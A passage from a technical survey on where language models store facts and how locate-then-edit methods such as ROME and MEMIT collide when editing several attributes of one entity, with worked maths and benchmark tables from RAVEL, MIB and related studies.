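In OLMo-7B, suppressing a neuron also harmed recall of the comparison entity. Across these four families, only 30% to 50% of the alternative forms of a name led to the same neuron. All 200 entities are popular, so the results may not hold for obscure ones.

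### Access points and stores

An access point is a part of the model that recall has to pass through to reach a fact. A store is the set of weights that determines what the fact is, for example that the answer is France and not Japan. The Obama neuron could be an access point for the facts about Obama without being their store.

Suppression and injection experiments cannot easily show whether an entity cell holds all of an entity's attributes or only identifies the entity, leaving later layers to supply the attributes. In either case, suppressing Obama's cell would remove his attributes and activating it would bring them back. Yona and colleagues favour the second reading and describe the cells as gating access to circuits spread across the model. Activating the cell while blocking the later MLP layers would be a more direct test, because facts held in the cell itself should then survive.

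One component can also be both the access point and the store. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised example in which a feature for Michael Jordan activates at his name, and its outgoing weights encode the facts about him. An entity cell also has outgoing weights, so it could store some attributes itself and depend on later layers for the rest.

Ferrando and colleagues give a clearer example of a model component that affects access to facts without storing them. They used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal state into a small number of learned directions. Some directions were active mainly for entities the model can recall facts about, and others mainly for entities it can't. The same directions work for basketball players, films, cities and songs. Adding the "unknown" direction at the name reduced later heads' attention to the name, even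 for well-known entities. It also made the chat version of the smaller Gemma model refuse nearly all questions in a test about unfamiliar entities. In one example, the model even refused a question about a famous basketball player. Because all unfamiliar entities share this direction, it can't contain that player's birthplace, though it can stop the model from retrieving it. The intervention was strong, since the added vector was about twice as large as the model's own state.

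A neuron can also control access to a relation instead of an entity. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a neuron that activates when a prompt asks for a state capital. On prompts that require going from Dallas to Texas to Austin, changing this one neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most examples. Suppressing it would presumably disturb the capital relation for many states, unlike suppressing an entity cell, which disturbs many relations for one entity.

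### Why one relation is harder to isolate than the whole entity

Suppose that an entity cell with activation $a$ writes the vector $a\,w$ at the name, and that $x$ is everything else in the subject representation. Suppose also that later layers score the current answer for relation $r$ by multiplying the representation by a fixed vector $u_r$. Then

$$\text{score}_r = u_r \cdot (x + a\,w)$$

and changing the activation by $\Delta a$ changes the score by $\Delta a\,(u_r \cdot w)$. The editor has only one number to adjust, and it affects every relation for which $u_r \cdot w$ is not zero. If the cell feeds later layers that look up the attributes, the details are more complicated, but all of those lookups still depend on the same number.

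Changing only the country requires a vector $\delta$ that changes the country score but no other, so that $u_r \cdot \delta = 0$ for every other relation. Such a vector exists as long as the country's readout vector is not a combination of the others. RAVEL, a benchmark for separating an entity's attributes, tests how far this is possible in real models. But if an edit is optimized only to produce a new country, nothing in the objective favors such a vector. When Yona and colleagues tried to change only the name of Obama's spouse by adding a vector at his name, they explicitly penalized changes to six other facts, such as his birthplace and party.

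ROME and MEMIT also make their changes at the name. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) compared how much each layer of GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B contributes to the old and new answers before and after an edit. Most of the added support for the new answer came from attention in the middle and late layers, although ROME and MEMIT change only MLP weights. That makes sense if the edit changes the vector at the name and unedited attention heads carry the change to the final token. But fine-tuning and in-context editing produced a similar pattern, so the result doesn't prove this explanation.

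Cao and colleagues also measured how often edits left other facts unchanged. They used 120 edits from CounterFact to test facts about other subjects, and 120 edits to well-known entities to test other facts about the same subject. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Model and method | Facts about other subjects | Other facts about the same subject |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 86 | 27 |
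| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 99 | 38 |
| GPT-2 XL, in-context editing | 17 | 39 |
| Llama 2 7B, ROME | 91 | 53 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 94 | 41 |
| Llama 2 7B, in-context editing | 34 | 86 |

For the two methods that write at the name, the damage is concentrated on the edited entity, as expected if its facts share an access point. In-context editing shows the reverse. The two columns come from different test sets, so the contrast between methods is more informative than the size of the gap between columns for any one method.

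## Two accounts of storage: separate entries or one combined vector

Recall passes through the vector at an entity's name, but this doesn't tell us how the weights store the facts. A model could store (Paris, country, France) and (Paris, official language, French) as two entries with different keys. Or it could store a single vector for Paris that contains both attributes, with later parts of the model selecting the one relevant to the prompt. Researchers have analyzed both possibilities mathematically, mostly for one-layer models.

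### One entry per fact

In the associative-memory account, a weight matrix is a sum of key-value products, like the toy matrix for Paris and Lyon, except that each key represents a subject and a relation together. A model that knows $R$ relations for each of $N$ subjects therefore needs $N \times R$ entries. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof about this kind of storage by Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2025). In that proof, every entity has a fixed random vector, and a one-layer transformer stores all the facts in its attention or MLP weights. The number of weights it needs grows roughly in proportion to $N \times R$.

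Some cost of this kind is unavoidable. If each of $K$ keys can have any of $V$ values, there are $V^K$ possible sets of facts. A model with $W$ parameters of $b$ bits each has at most $2^{bW}$ different settings, so to be able to store any of these sets it needs

$$bW \ge K \log_2 V$$

For 4,096 subjects with 16 relations each and 4,096 possible attributes, there are 65,536 facts at 12 bits each, or about 786,000 bits. Both accounts require the model to store these bits, but they differ about where.

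Until recently, it was unclear how an MLP could get close to this limit. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to calculate suitable weights directly instead of training them. The MLP's encoder turns each key into a short code, and its decoder expands the code into a vector that matches the right value better than any other. If the values are easy enough to tell apart, the MLP needs about $K \log V$ parameters, whereas the proven figure for the construction by Nichani and colleagues is $K \log^{12} V$. In practice, trained MLPs still needed about 20 times fewer parameters than the constructed ones.

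In a follow-up, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, proved that an MLP is equivalent to an associative memory once its hidden activations are suitably rescaled. They also calculated how much the stored facts interfere. When the model looks up a fact, the right answer gets a signal from its own entry, and all the other entries add cross-talk. If keys and values point in random directions, the right answer beats every wrong one by at least

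$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{m\,d}}$$

where $F$ is the number of facts, $m$ the MLP's hidden width, $d$ the length of the vectors and $C$ a constant. Adding facts without widening the MLP therefore leaves less room for error. Cross-talk also increases when the keys are bunched together. This could matter for facts about one entity, because the keys for the country and the language of Paris are presumably more alike than the keys for two unrelated facts. Garcia and colleagues did not test this.

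### Replacing the whole memory

The researchers tested editing on a one-layer transformer that could name the author of each of 16,384 books. They had first trained an MLP to store these facts, then frozen it and trained the rest of the transformer to use it. To edit some of the facts, they trained a new MLP on the complete revised list and swapped it in, leaving everything else unchanged. The table compares this with three locate-then-edit methods when 10% of the books are assigned new authors. Scores are in percent, and specificity is accuracy on the other 90%.

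| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP swapping | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 48.2 | 48.2 | 76.6 |
| MEMIT | 0.4 | 0.3 | 99.5 |
| ROME | 83.4 | 83.2 | 0.1 |

The editing methods themselves must be responsible for much of this damage. Each book has one fact and each author one book, so no two edits share a subject. The replacement MLP holds the revised facts almost perfectly, so there is enough storage. ROME wiped out nearly all the unedited facts even when only 2% of the authors changed.

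The comparison is somewhat unfair to those methods. The researchers had to adapt ROME to a single layer, and they left out its random prefixes and the penalty that limits its side effects. When they repeated the experiment with a constructed MLP twice as wide, the best locate-then-edit score, averaged over the three measures, rose from 55.0% to 84.7%. Swapping also requires a complete list of the facts in the MLP, which nobody has for a pretrained model. The experiment used only one relation, so it can't show whether changing a book's author would also change its publisher.

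### All of an entity's facts in one vector

Ravfogel and colleagues propose a different arrangement, which they call geometric. The vector for each subject already contains all $R$ of its attributes, and a small MLP, which stores no facts about any particular subject, selects the one needed to answer the prompt.

Their Theorem 4.1 concerns questions with one subject and one relation. It states that a one-layer transformer can answer all of them correctly with entity vectors of length

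$$d = 6R\log_2 N + 1$$

and an MLP whose width grows only in proportion to $R \log N$. The vector for a subject consists of $R$ blocks, one per relation, plus one number that is used to indicate the relation. Each block contains a code for an attribute, made up of the numbers +1 and −1. With $6 \log_2 N$ numbers per block, it is possible to choose $N$ codes that are different enough from each other for the model to tell them apart. Doubling the number of subjects therefore adds only six numbers to each block. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the formula gives a length of 1,153.

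The facts have moved from the weights used for computation to a table in which the model looks up each token's vector, but they take up no less space overall. The table holds $N$ of these vectors, or about $6NR \log_2 N$ numbers, which again grows with the number of facts.

A small example shows how the selection works. Suppose there are two relations, country (number 1) and language (number 2), and that the codes are only two numbers long:

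- France is (1, 1) and French is (1, −1).
- Japan is (−1, 1) and Japanese is (−1, −1).

The vector for Paris is then (1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0), with the country block first and the language block second. The vector for the word "language" is (0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2). Attention adds the two vectors, which gives (1, 1 | 1, −1 | 2), and the MLP has to extract the language block.

It does so with a gate built from ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, written $[\,\cdot\,]_+$. If $j$ is the number of the relation in the prompt, the gate for block $\ell$ has strength $g = 2|\ell - j|$, and it turns each number $x$ in that block into

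$$[x - g]_+ - [-x - g]_+$$

When $g$ is 0, this is just $x$. When $g$ is 2 or more, both brackets are negative for $x = 1$ and for $x = -1$, so the result is 0. For the language question, this gives:

| | Country block | Language block |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Strength of the gate | 2 | 0 |
| After the gate | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |

Adding the blocks gives (1, −1), the code for French. For the country question, the strengths are reversed and the answer is France. The same MLP works for Lyon or Tokyo, because nothing in it depends on the city.

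Ravfogel and colleagues also give a version without an MLP, in which $R$ attention heads each copy one block. This version is closer to how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J recall facts, since both models rely mostly on late attention layers for this step.

### What trained models do

The theorem shows that such a solution exists, but not that training will find it. To test whether it does, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects with 2 to 16 relations each. The attributes were random, so the model couldn't predict any of them from the others. With vectors of length 128 or more, the models memorised every fact. In a control experiment, the researchers kept the subjects' vectors at their random starting values, which forced the models to store the facts in their other weights. These models needed vectors of length 512 to memorise the facts when each subject had 16 relations.

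The researchers then fixed the number of relations at eight and varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768. The minimum vector length grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects, as the theorem predicts. With random vectors, it grew much faster, as a power of that number.

A vector of length 128 has only eight numbers for each of 16 relations, compared with 72 in the theorem. The trained vectors therefore can't be divided into blocks as large as those in the proof, but their attributes were still easy to separate. For each relation, the researchers fitted a linear map from a subject's vector to the vector of its attribute, and tested it on subjects not used in the fitting. The maps were almost always right when the model had enough capacity. They did no better than chance for the random vectors.

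They then used these maps to change one attribute of a subject at a time, with the smallest change to its vector that should work. In models with enough capacity, the answer for that relation usually changed as intended while the answers for the other relations stayed the same. So one attribute in a combined vector can be edited without changing the others, at least in a small model and by someone who knows how the model reads each attribute. The method took some tuning, since the full maps gave noisier results than simplified ones, and the researchers reported the best simplification for each model.

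The most direct test of what the MLP does assigned new random facts to every subject and used the maps to calculate vectors that should encode them. With these vectors in place, the frozen MLP answered many of the questions about the new facts correctly without further training. An MLP that had stored the original facts would have done no better than chance.

When the vectors are too short, a subject's attributes have to share space, and the model starts to give one in place of another. With 16 relations and vectors of length 48, accuracy was 59%, and 84% of the errors were another attribute of the same subject, compared with 0.37% expected from random guessing. In a model with random vectors and similar accuracy, 39% of the errors were of this kind, so learned vectors make these errors more common but aren't their only cause.

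Each training example in these experiments gave only one fact, so the clustering, as defined earlier, was 1. The models still combined up to 16 attributes in one vector. A shared representation therefore does not require passages that group facts by subject. Apparently, it is enough that the same token has to lead to all the answers.

The experiments also come fairly close to the missing test of whether more facts per subject make editing harder, since the researchers varied the number of facts and then changed single attributes. But they changed the vectors directly instead of using an editing method. They also capped training at the same number of steps in every run, so a model with more relations could get less training on each fact.

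### Questions that take two steps

The combined vector works less well for questions such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?". The vector for x identifies his wife, but her mother is stored in the wife's vector, and the prompt doesn't name the wife. A model that has to answer immediately can either look up the wife's mother in its weights, which then have to contain facts about everyone, or use an answer already stored in the vector for x.

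Storing answers in advance takes much more space as questions gain steps. With 16 relations, there are 256 two-step questions about each subject and 65,536 four-step questions. Ravfogel and colleagues counted the possible tables of answers to prove that some of this extra storage is unavoidable. Different tables require different parameters, so the weights and vectors together must have enough bits to distinguish all the tables. If the vectors are short, the weights must hold the remaining bits. This lower bound on the weights disappears only when each vector has room for about $R^k$ answers to $k$-step questions, where $R$ is the number of relations. For vectors of intermediate length, the researchers don't know exactly how many weights a model needs.

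A model can avoid this problem by writing out the intermediate answer. Once it has written the wife's name, her vector is available, and only a one-step question remains. In experiments with 2,048 subjects, models trained to write out each step were almost always right, even with 16 relations and four steps. Models that had to answer immediately got much worse as the number of steps and relations grew.

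### What each account predicts for an edit

Nobody has tested these two accounts against each other by editing a pretrained model, so the predictions here are inferences from the mathematics.

If facts are separate entries, an edit should replace the value for one key. How much else changes depends on how similar the other keys are. Suppose the key for a fact is $(s + r)/\sqrt{2}$, where $s$ and $r$ are unit vectors for the subject and the relation, and all the subject and relation vectors are at right angles to each other. The key for the country of Paris then has an overlap of 1/2 with the keys for the language of Paris and the country of Lyon. An edit that changes the output for the country of Paris by $\Delta v$ changes the other two outputs by $\Delta v/2$. The construction by Garcia and colleagues approximately squares these overlaps, which would reduce the side effect to about $\Delta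 v/4$. In either case, the edit should affect other facts about Paris and the countries of other cities about equally.

If the facts about Paris are in one vector, changing that vector should affect only Paris, but it may also change attributes that the edit wasn't meant to change. In the worked example, adding (−2, 0) to the country block moves Paris to Japan and leaves its language as French. Adding it to both blocks also moves Paris to Japan, but changes its language to Japanese. Both changes give the same answer to the country question, so an edit optimised only for that answer could make either change. Changing the selecting MLP instead would be worse, because every city uses it.

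Cao and colleagues found that most of the damage from ROME edits was to other facts about the same subject, which seems to fit the second prediction better. However, ROME computes its key from the subject's name alone, so it would probably damage those facts even if the model had originally stored them separately.

The accounts also differ on what happens when an entity has many facts. With separate entries, another fact about Paris uses about as much capacity as a fact about anything else, and causes extra problems only if its key resembles those of the other Paris facts. With a combined vector of fixed length, every new attribute of Paris leaves less room for the existing ones. The errors in the models with short vectors show this kind of crowding, but those models had not been edited, and all their subjects had the same number of facts.

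When one fact follows from another, the effect of an edit depends largely on whether the model already stores the second fact or derives it when asked. Suppose someone edits a model to place Paris in Japan, then asks for the currency of the country that Paris is in. A model that first finds the country and then looks up its currency should answer yen, but one that stores the currency in the vector for Paris will still answer euro unless the edit also changes the stored currency.

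### From one layer to real models

Real models could well use both forms of storage. A relation that comes after the name can't influence the model's state at the name, so an MLP there cannot have separate entries for the country and the language of Paris. But it can have one entry for Paris, whose value is a vector containing several attributes. The MLP would then be an associative memory with one entry per entity, and later layers would select from the combined vector it returns. An entity cell would be an extreme case, in which most of the key is a single neuron. Separate entries for each subject-relation pair would still be possible at later tokens, where attention can combine the two.

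Most real names also need something like this, because they span several tokens and have no single vector in the embedding table. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the combined vector might instead form in the middle layers. They tested this in five pretrained models by fitting linear maps from the model's state at a name to the output vector for the first token of the right attribute. At the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the maps ranked the right token first for 65% of facts about people and 40% of facts about films, averaged over relations. On a separate set of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata that the models could demonstrably recall, the figure was 53% to 55% in three models, compared with 14% to 18% for always choosing the most common answer.

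These results show that many attributes are present at the name in a simple form, but they don't show that the model uses them in that form, because the researchers did not change anything in the pretrained models. Some of the maps' success may also come from the names themselves, which often hint at a person's language or country. The maps already worked to some extent on the input vectors, before any layer had processed them.

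The evidence for the associative account in real models is also indirect. Garcia and colleagues recorded the inputs and outputs of a middle MLP in a small Qwen3 model as it read Wikipedia text, and used these vectors as keys and values for their constructed MLPs. The number of parameters the constructed MLPs needed still grew as predicted. But the pairs came from arbitrary tokens and weren't known facts, and the experiment doesn't show how Qwen3's own MLP stores information.

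The facts in the toy models are random, which is perhaps the biggest difference from real text. Knowing that a city is in France makes its language, currency and continent much easier to predict, so a model can save space by letting these attributes share part of a representation. Ravfogel and colleagues expect the best arrangement for such data to reflect these regularities instead of encoding each fact independently. The country would then have no separate block for an edit to change.

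## Whether one attribute can be separated from the others

If related attributes of Paris share part of its representation in a pretrained model, changing the representation of one of them may also change the others. This condition is called attribute entanglement, and it can arise for three reasons:

- One attribute implies the other. A city in France must be in Europe, although a city in Europe need not be in France.
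- The attributes are correlated in the data. Most cities in France speak French, but a city could change country and keep its language.
- Their vectors overlap without either reason. The model may simply have too little room to keep them apart, or may use the same machinery for both.

The cause matters when judging an edit, because it is useful for a model to change the continent along with the country, while a change that comes only from overlapping vectors is always a fault. The cause can't be identified from the model's behaviour, since all three causes produce the same symptom.

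### Copying part of Tokyo into Paris

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a test of how far attributes can be pulled apart. The dataset includes 3,552 cities with six attributes each (country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude), as well as Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. To test a candidate for the part of the representation that carries the country, the researchers proceed as follows:

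1. They run the model on a sentence such as "Tokyo is a large city" and save its state at the last token of the name, in a chosen layer.
2. They run it on a prompt about the country of Paris, and at the same place replace only the candidate part with Tokyo's.
3. They let the model finish. If it now answers Japan, the candidate has passed the cause test.
4. They repeat the swap on prompts about the other attributes. If the model still answers French for the language, the candidate has passed the isolation test for language.

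For the most successful methods, the candidate part is a subspace, meaning a small set of directions. If the columns of $U$ are unit vectors at right angles that span it, the swap is

$$h' = h_{Paris} + U U^{\top}(h_{Tokyo} - h_{Paris})$$

Everything outside the subspace stays as it was for Paris. The cause score is the share of swaps that produce Tokyo's value for the target attribute. The isolation score is the share of swaps that leave the answer unchanged, averaged over the other attributes. The overall score is the mean of the two.

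In RAVEL, isolating the country means changing it without changing other attributes, including the continent. Intervening on a perfect country subspace would therefore make the model place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. RAVEL measures whether attributes can be separated and does not assess whether separating them is desirable.

The table gives the original scores for Llama-2 7B, in percent. One column shows results on entities that were not in the method's training data, and the other shows results on unseen prompts.

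| What the researchers swapped | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Directions found by an adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Single dimensions, trained for cause | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Single dimensions, trained for cause and isolation | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| A subspace, trained for cause | 56.5 | 57.3 |
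| A subspace, trained for cause and isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because a method that changed nothing would score 0 for cause and about 100 for isolation, or about 50 overall. Several of the real methods scored lower than that. Larger subspaces generally raised the cause score and lowered the isolation score.

The method behind the two subspace rows is distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions by trying swaps and adjusting the directions until the model gives the intended answers. When Huang and colleagues trained it only to produce the right new answer, swapping a city's continent also changed its time zone 62% of the time. Most of these side effects disappeared when they also penalised changes to the other attributes. The time zone was therefore separable, and the side effect came from how the researchers had chosen the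 subspace. An edit optimised only for its new answer has the same weakness.

Country and language stayed entangled even with the penalty, as did latitude and longitude. All five methods trained with labels had trouble separating these pairs, which makes it more likely that the difficulty lies in the model. Country and language are obviously correlated. Neither latitude nor longitude implies the other, and the researchers describe them as the least correlated of the pairs they discuss. They share only a type of answer, a number of degrees, so they are the best candidate here for overlap that the facts themselves don't explain.

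### Later scores

In *MIB*, a wider benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) repeated the test for the continent, country and language of cities in two newer models. They trained DAS directly on the benchmark's measure, the share of swaps after which the model gives the expected answer. Half of the test prompts are about the swapped attribute and half are about another one, so a method that changes nothing should again score roughly 50. The table shows each method's result at its best layer.

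| Method | Gemma-2 2B: continent | country | language | Llama-3.1 8B: continent | country | language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Selected dimensions | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Whole state | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

Mueller and colleagues read this as evidence that the attributes can be separated, though the results are weaker for Llama. That seems fair for the continent. But the Paris edit would change the country, and the country scores of 64 to 67 are not far above the score for doing nothing. The researchers tried swaps at both the name and the last token of the prompt and kept whichever worked better in each layer, so some of these scores may not reflect the subject representation.

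In *SAEBench*, an evaluation of sparse autoencoders, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) report a much higher RAVEL score of 0.87, which they obtained as a reference point by training a subspace and a mask together, using labels. The increase from 0.66 is not evidence of progress in separating attributes, because they kept only the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates that the model handled best, and tested only three attributes for each of two kinds of entity. They did not test latitude and longitude, one of the two pairs that were hard to separate.

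They also point out that changing a few important features can switch an answer even when the model spreads the attribute over many more. A successful swap therefore shows that a subspace can control the answer, but not that it holds everything the model stores about that attribute.

Some entanglement comes from the tools used to separate attributes. A sparse autoencoder is trained to describe each state with as few active features as possible. Mumbai should activate both a feature for India and one for Asia, but since India implies Asia, the autoencoder can activate one feature instead of two by learning "India" and "Asia except India". Changing the Asia feature would then miss every Indian city. Karvonen and colleagues, following earlier work, call this feature absorption. They found that Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow concepts at several levels at once, did best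 on both absorption and RAVEL at the usual levels of sparsity. But absorption probably isn't the main obstacle to separating attributes, because a change to autoencoder training described in *C²R* (2026) clearly reduces absorption but barely changes the RAVEL score.

How separable an attribute appears also depends on how much weight the researcher gives to changing that attribute and how much to leaving the others unchanged. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), which isolates the language of cities in Llama-3.1 8B, trains on five examples about language for every example about any of the other five attributes, which favours changing the language over preserving the rest.

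### Overlap between whole facts

RAVEL compares attributes of one entity. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, looked for overlap between any two facts, including facts about different entities, in a collection of 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects. Their score, CLaRE, takes the model's state at the last token of the subject, in the last of the layers that locate-then-edit methods treat as storing facts. For two facts $i$ and $j$ with states $h_i$ and $h_j$, it is the cosine of the angle between them:

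$$\text{CLaRE}(i,j) = \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\|h_i\|\,\|h_j\|}$$

The score is 1 when the states point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Computing it requires only a partial run of the model on each prompt, with no editing or training.

To test whether the CLaRE score predicts damage, Baser and colleagues edited three models with five locate-then-edit methods, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. For each model, they took 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and an unedited one, and measured how much the edit changed the model's output for the unedited fact. They measured this by the distance between the full sets of output scores before and after the edit, and by the change in the log-probability of the original answer. CLaRE's rank correlation with these changes was between 0.70 and 0.92, where 1 would mean it ordered the pairs perfectly. An older method, which compares how training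 on each fact would change the weights, had correlations of 0.31 to 0.69.

There are reasons to discount these figures somewhat. The researchers chose pairs that cover a wide range of effect sizes, which tends to produce higher correlations than choosing pairs at random. For Llama 3, the correlation with the distance measure is 0.80 to 0.88 in the main results but only 0.62 to 0.71 in the comparison of layers, although both should measure the same quantity. A shift in the output also does not necessarily change the answer. The effects were small below a score of about 0.7, and above it they rose sharply but varied more. In GPT-2 XL, the capitals of Denmark and Sweden score 0.88, yet changing Denmark's capital to London hardly changed the probability of Stockholm.

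Unlike RAVEL, the score also can't test whether the attributes of one entity can be separated. The state at a name can't depend on what follows it, so any two facts about Paris score exactly 1 if the name comes first in both prompts. The states can differ only when the relation comes before the name, as in "The place of birth of Audrey Hepburn is", and the difference then reflects the wording as well as any difference between the attributes.

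#### Do the clusters follow subjects or relations?

Baser and colleagues linked every pair of facts that scored above 0.7 and used a standard algorithm to find densely linked groups. One group in GPT-J has 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9% of its links join facts about different subjects. They take this as evidence of substantial interference between entities.

That is right, but two facts are still much more likely to be linked if they share a subject, even in a group where most links connect facts about different subjects. With about three facts per subject, only about 0.2% of all possible pairs in the group would share a subject, compared with 12.1% of the actual links. The exact share of possible pairs depends on how unevenly the facts are spread across subjects. In a small GPT-2 XL group of 54 facts about nine subjects, about 9% of possible pairs would share a subject, compared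 with 70.6% of links.

The cross-subject links seem to depend more on the kind of subject than on the relation. In GPT-J, the 50 facts with the most links are all about film and pop stars, such as Kate Winslet and Audrey Hepburn, and cover birthplaces, spouses, schools and citizenships. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3, most are about countries, and cover capitals, currencies, anthems and heads of government. This impression comes from lists of the most connected facts, since the researchers did not count how many links join facts with the same relation.

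The researchers describe their result as correlational, and the editing methods would probably produce part of the correlation on their own. All five methods change MLP weights that respond to the state at the subject's name. Two names that produce similar states also produce similar keys, so an edit to one partly carries over to the other. A method that edited a different part of the model might cause a different pattern of damage.

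### From a direction to a weight change

Suppose someone has found a vector $\delta$ which, when added to the model's activations at the name "Paris", makes the model place Paris in Japan and changes nothing else. This vector is enough for a RAVEL-style experiment, because the researcher decides when to add it. A weight change has to add it automatically whenever the text names Paris, and only then.

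The simplest change to an output matrix that does this for the Paris key is

$$\Delta W = \frac{\delta\,k_{Paris}^{\top}}{\|k_{Paris}\|^2}$$

Because real keys overlap, other cities also receive part of $\delta$. If the Lyon key has the same length as the Paris key and the cosine between them is 0.3, Lyon's country moves three tenths of the way towards Japan, while its language stays the same. The edit therefore affects another entity even though the direction isolates the attribute perfectly. Actual methods choose the change more carefully, but they still need both a vector that affects only one attribute and a key that picks out only one entity, and RAVEL tests only the vector.

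The choice of layer also matters. Huang and colleagues found that isolation of the country attribute in Llama-2 7B rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, and the overall score peaked at layer 16, halfway through the model. Locate-then-edit methods usually stop editing at a much earlier layer. In the settings Baser and colleagues collected from a common editing toolkit, the last edited layer is about a third of the way through the model, and slightly earlier in Llama 7B. These methods may therefore edit layers where the country is still hard to separate from the other attributes.

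An edit to Paris is easier in one respect, though, because it needs only one vector for one city, while the subspace in RAVEL has to work for every city, including cities the method has never seen. Even if country and language are inseparable in general, there could still be a vector that changes Paris's country without changing its language, but the editor would have to look for it. Some methods newer than ROME and MEMIT do look for one, by targeting a single relation.

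RAVEL and its two successors don't test whether a vector that isolates an attribute in the activations still does so when written into the weights. To test this, researchers would need to find a vector that passes the isolation test for one city, write it into the weights, and then ask the model about that city's other attributes and about other cities. Comparing the results with those of an ordinary edit at the same layer would show how much of the damage comes from the choice of vector and how much from the key.

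## Why edits to several relations of one subject collide

Making a model consistently place Paris in Japan takes several edits, and ROME and MEMIT write all of them at the last token of "Paris". If every prompt starts with the name, the edits have the same key but require different values. This is a key collision, and its effect follows from MEMIT's formula for changing a weight matrix.

### The MEMIT update

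For one layer, MEMIT replaces the output matrix $W_0$ with

$$W = W_0 + (V - W_0 K)\,K^{\top}\,(C + K K^{\top})^{-1}$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $K$ has one column per edit, the key at the last token of the subject.
- $V$ also has one column per edit, the value that the layer should return for that key.
- $V - W_0K$ is the gap between what the layer should return and what it returns now.
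- $C$ stands for everything the layer already stores. Meng and colleagues have no list of the keys a model acquired in training, so they take the average of $kk^{\top}$ over a sample of ordinary inputs and multiply it by a constant, typically 15,000. A larger constant protects old contents more and makes the edits weaker.

The formula solves a least-squares problem. If $W_0$ is already the best fit to the old key-value pairs, $W$ is the matrix with the smallest total squared error over the old and new pairs together. This compromise works well as long as the keys differ enough for the matrix to map each one close to its own value.

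MEMIT computes the values in a separate step. For each edit, it uses gradient descent to find a shift $\delta$ in the model's state at the subject's name that makes the model predict the new object. It then spreads this shift over several layers, starting with the lowest and recomputing the model's states after each one. It finds the shifts for the country of Paris and for its language independently.

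### One key with several targets

Suppose that a batch contains $N$ edits to one subject and that all of them have exactly the same key $k$. Let $\bar v$ be the mean of the $N$ target values. The two products in the formula then simplify to

$$K K^{\top} = N k k^{\top}, \qquad (V - W_0 K)K^{\top} = N(\bar v - W_0 k)\,k^{\top}$$

The individual targets have already disappeared, and only their mean is left. Now define $c = k^{\top} C^{-1} k$, which measures how easily an edit can move the layer's output for this key. It is large when the key is unlike the old keys or when the constant in $C$ is small. A standard identity for inverting such a sum (the Sherman–Morrison formula) gives

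$$k^{\top}(C + N k k^{\top})^{-1} = \frac{k^{\top} C^{-1}}{1 + Nc}$$

and the edited layer's output for the key is therefore

$$W k = W_0 k + \frac{Nc}{1 + Nc}\,(\bar v - W_0 k)$$

The output moves towards the mean of the targets. More edits bring it closer to the mean, but each target makes up a smaller part of that mean. If $W_0 k = 0$, the output contains each target with a weight of $c/(1+Nc)$. With $c = 4$, an arbitrary value chosen for easy arithmetic, the weights are:

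| Edits to the subject | Weight of each target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.01 |

Using several layers doesn't solve this. Later layers can make up a shortfall that all the edits share, but once the state at the name reaches the mean of the targets, the remaining gaps between it and the targets sum to zero, so the formula produces no further update.

Making the two edits one after the other gives a different result. The first edit writes $0.8\,v_1$. The second moves the output four fifths of the way from there to $v_2$:

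$$0.8\,v_1 + 0.8\,(v_2 - 0.8\,v_1) = 0.16\,v_1 + 0.8\,v_2$$

The second edit is as strong as if it were the only one, but just 0.16 of the first remains.

This calculation assumes that the editor fixed both targets in advance. In practice, editors compute the second target on the model after the first edit. In MEMIT, that target is the layer's current output plus a new shift, so the update adds to the first edit instead of pulling the output away from it. Both edits could then, in principle, remain in place.

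The combined vector for Paris from the earlier worked example shows all of these cases. It was (1, 1 | 1, −1), with France in the country block and French in the language block. Moving the city to Japan requires the shift (−2, 0 | 0, 0), and changing its language to Japanese requires (0, 0 | −2, 0). Again with $c = 4$:

| How the editor makes the two changes | Resulting vector | Nearest country | Nearest language |
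|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly, with two separate targets | (0.11, 1 \| 0.11, −1) | France | French |
| In turn, with targets fixed in advance | (0.68, 1 \| −0.6, −1) | France | Japanese |
| In turn, with the second target recomputed | (−0.6, 1 \| −0.6, −1) | Japan | Japanese |
| As one target containing both shifts | (−0.6, 1 \| −0.6, −1) | Japan | Japanese |

In this case, there is a vector that places Paris in Japan and makes Japanese its language. The joint edit doesn't produce it because the least-squares formula averages the two shifts instead of adding them, as it would need to.

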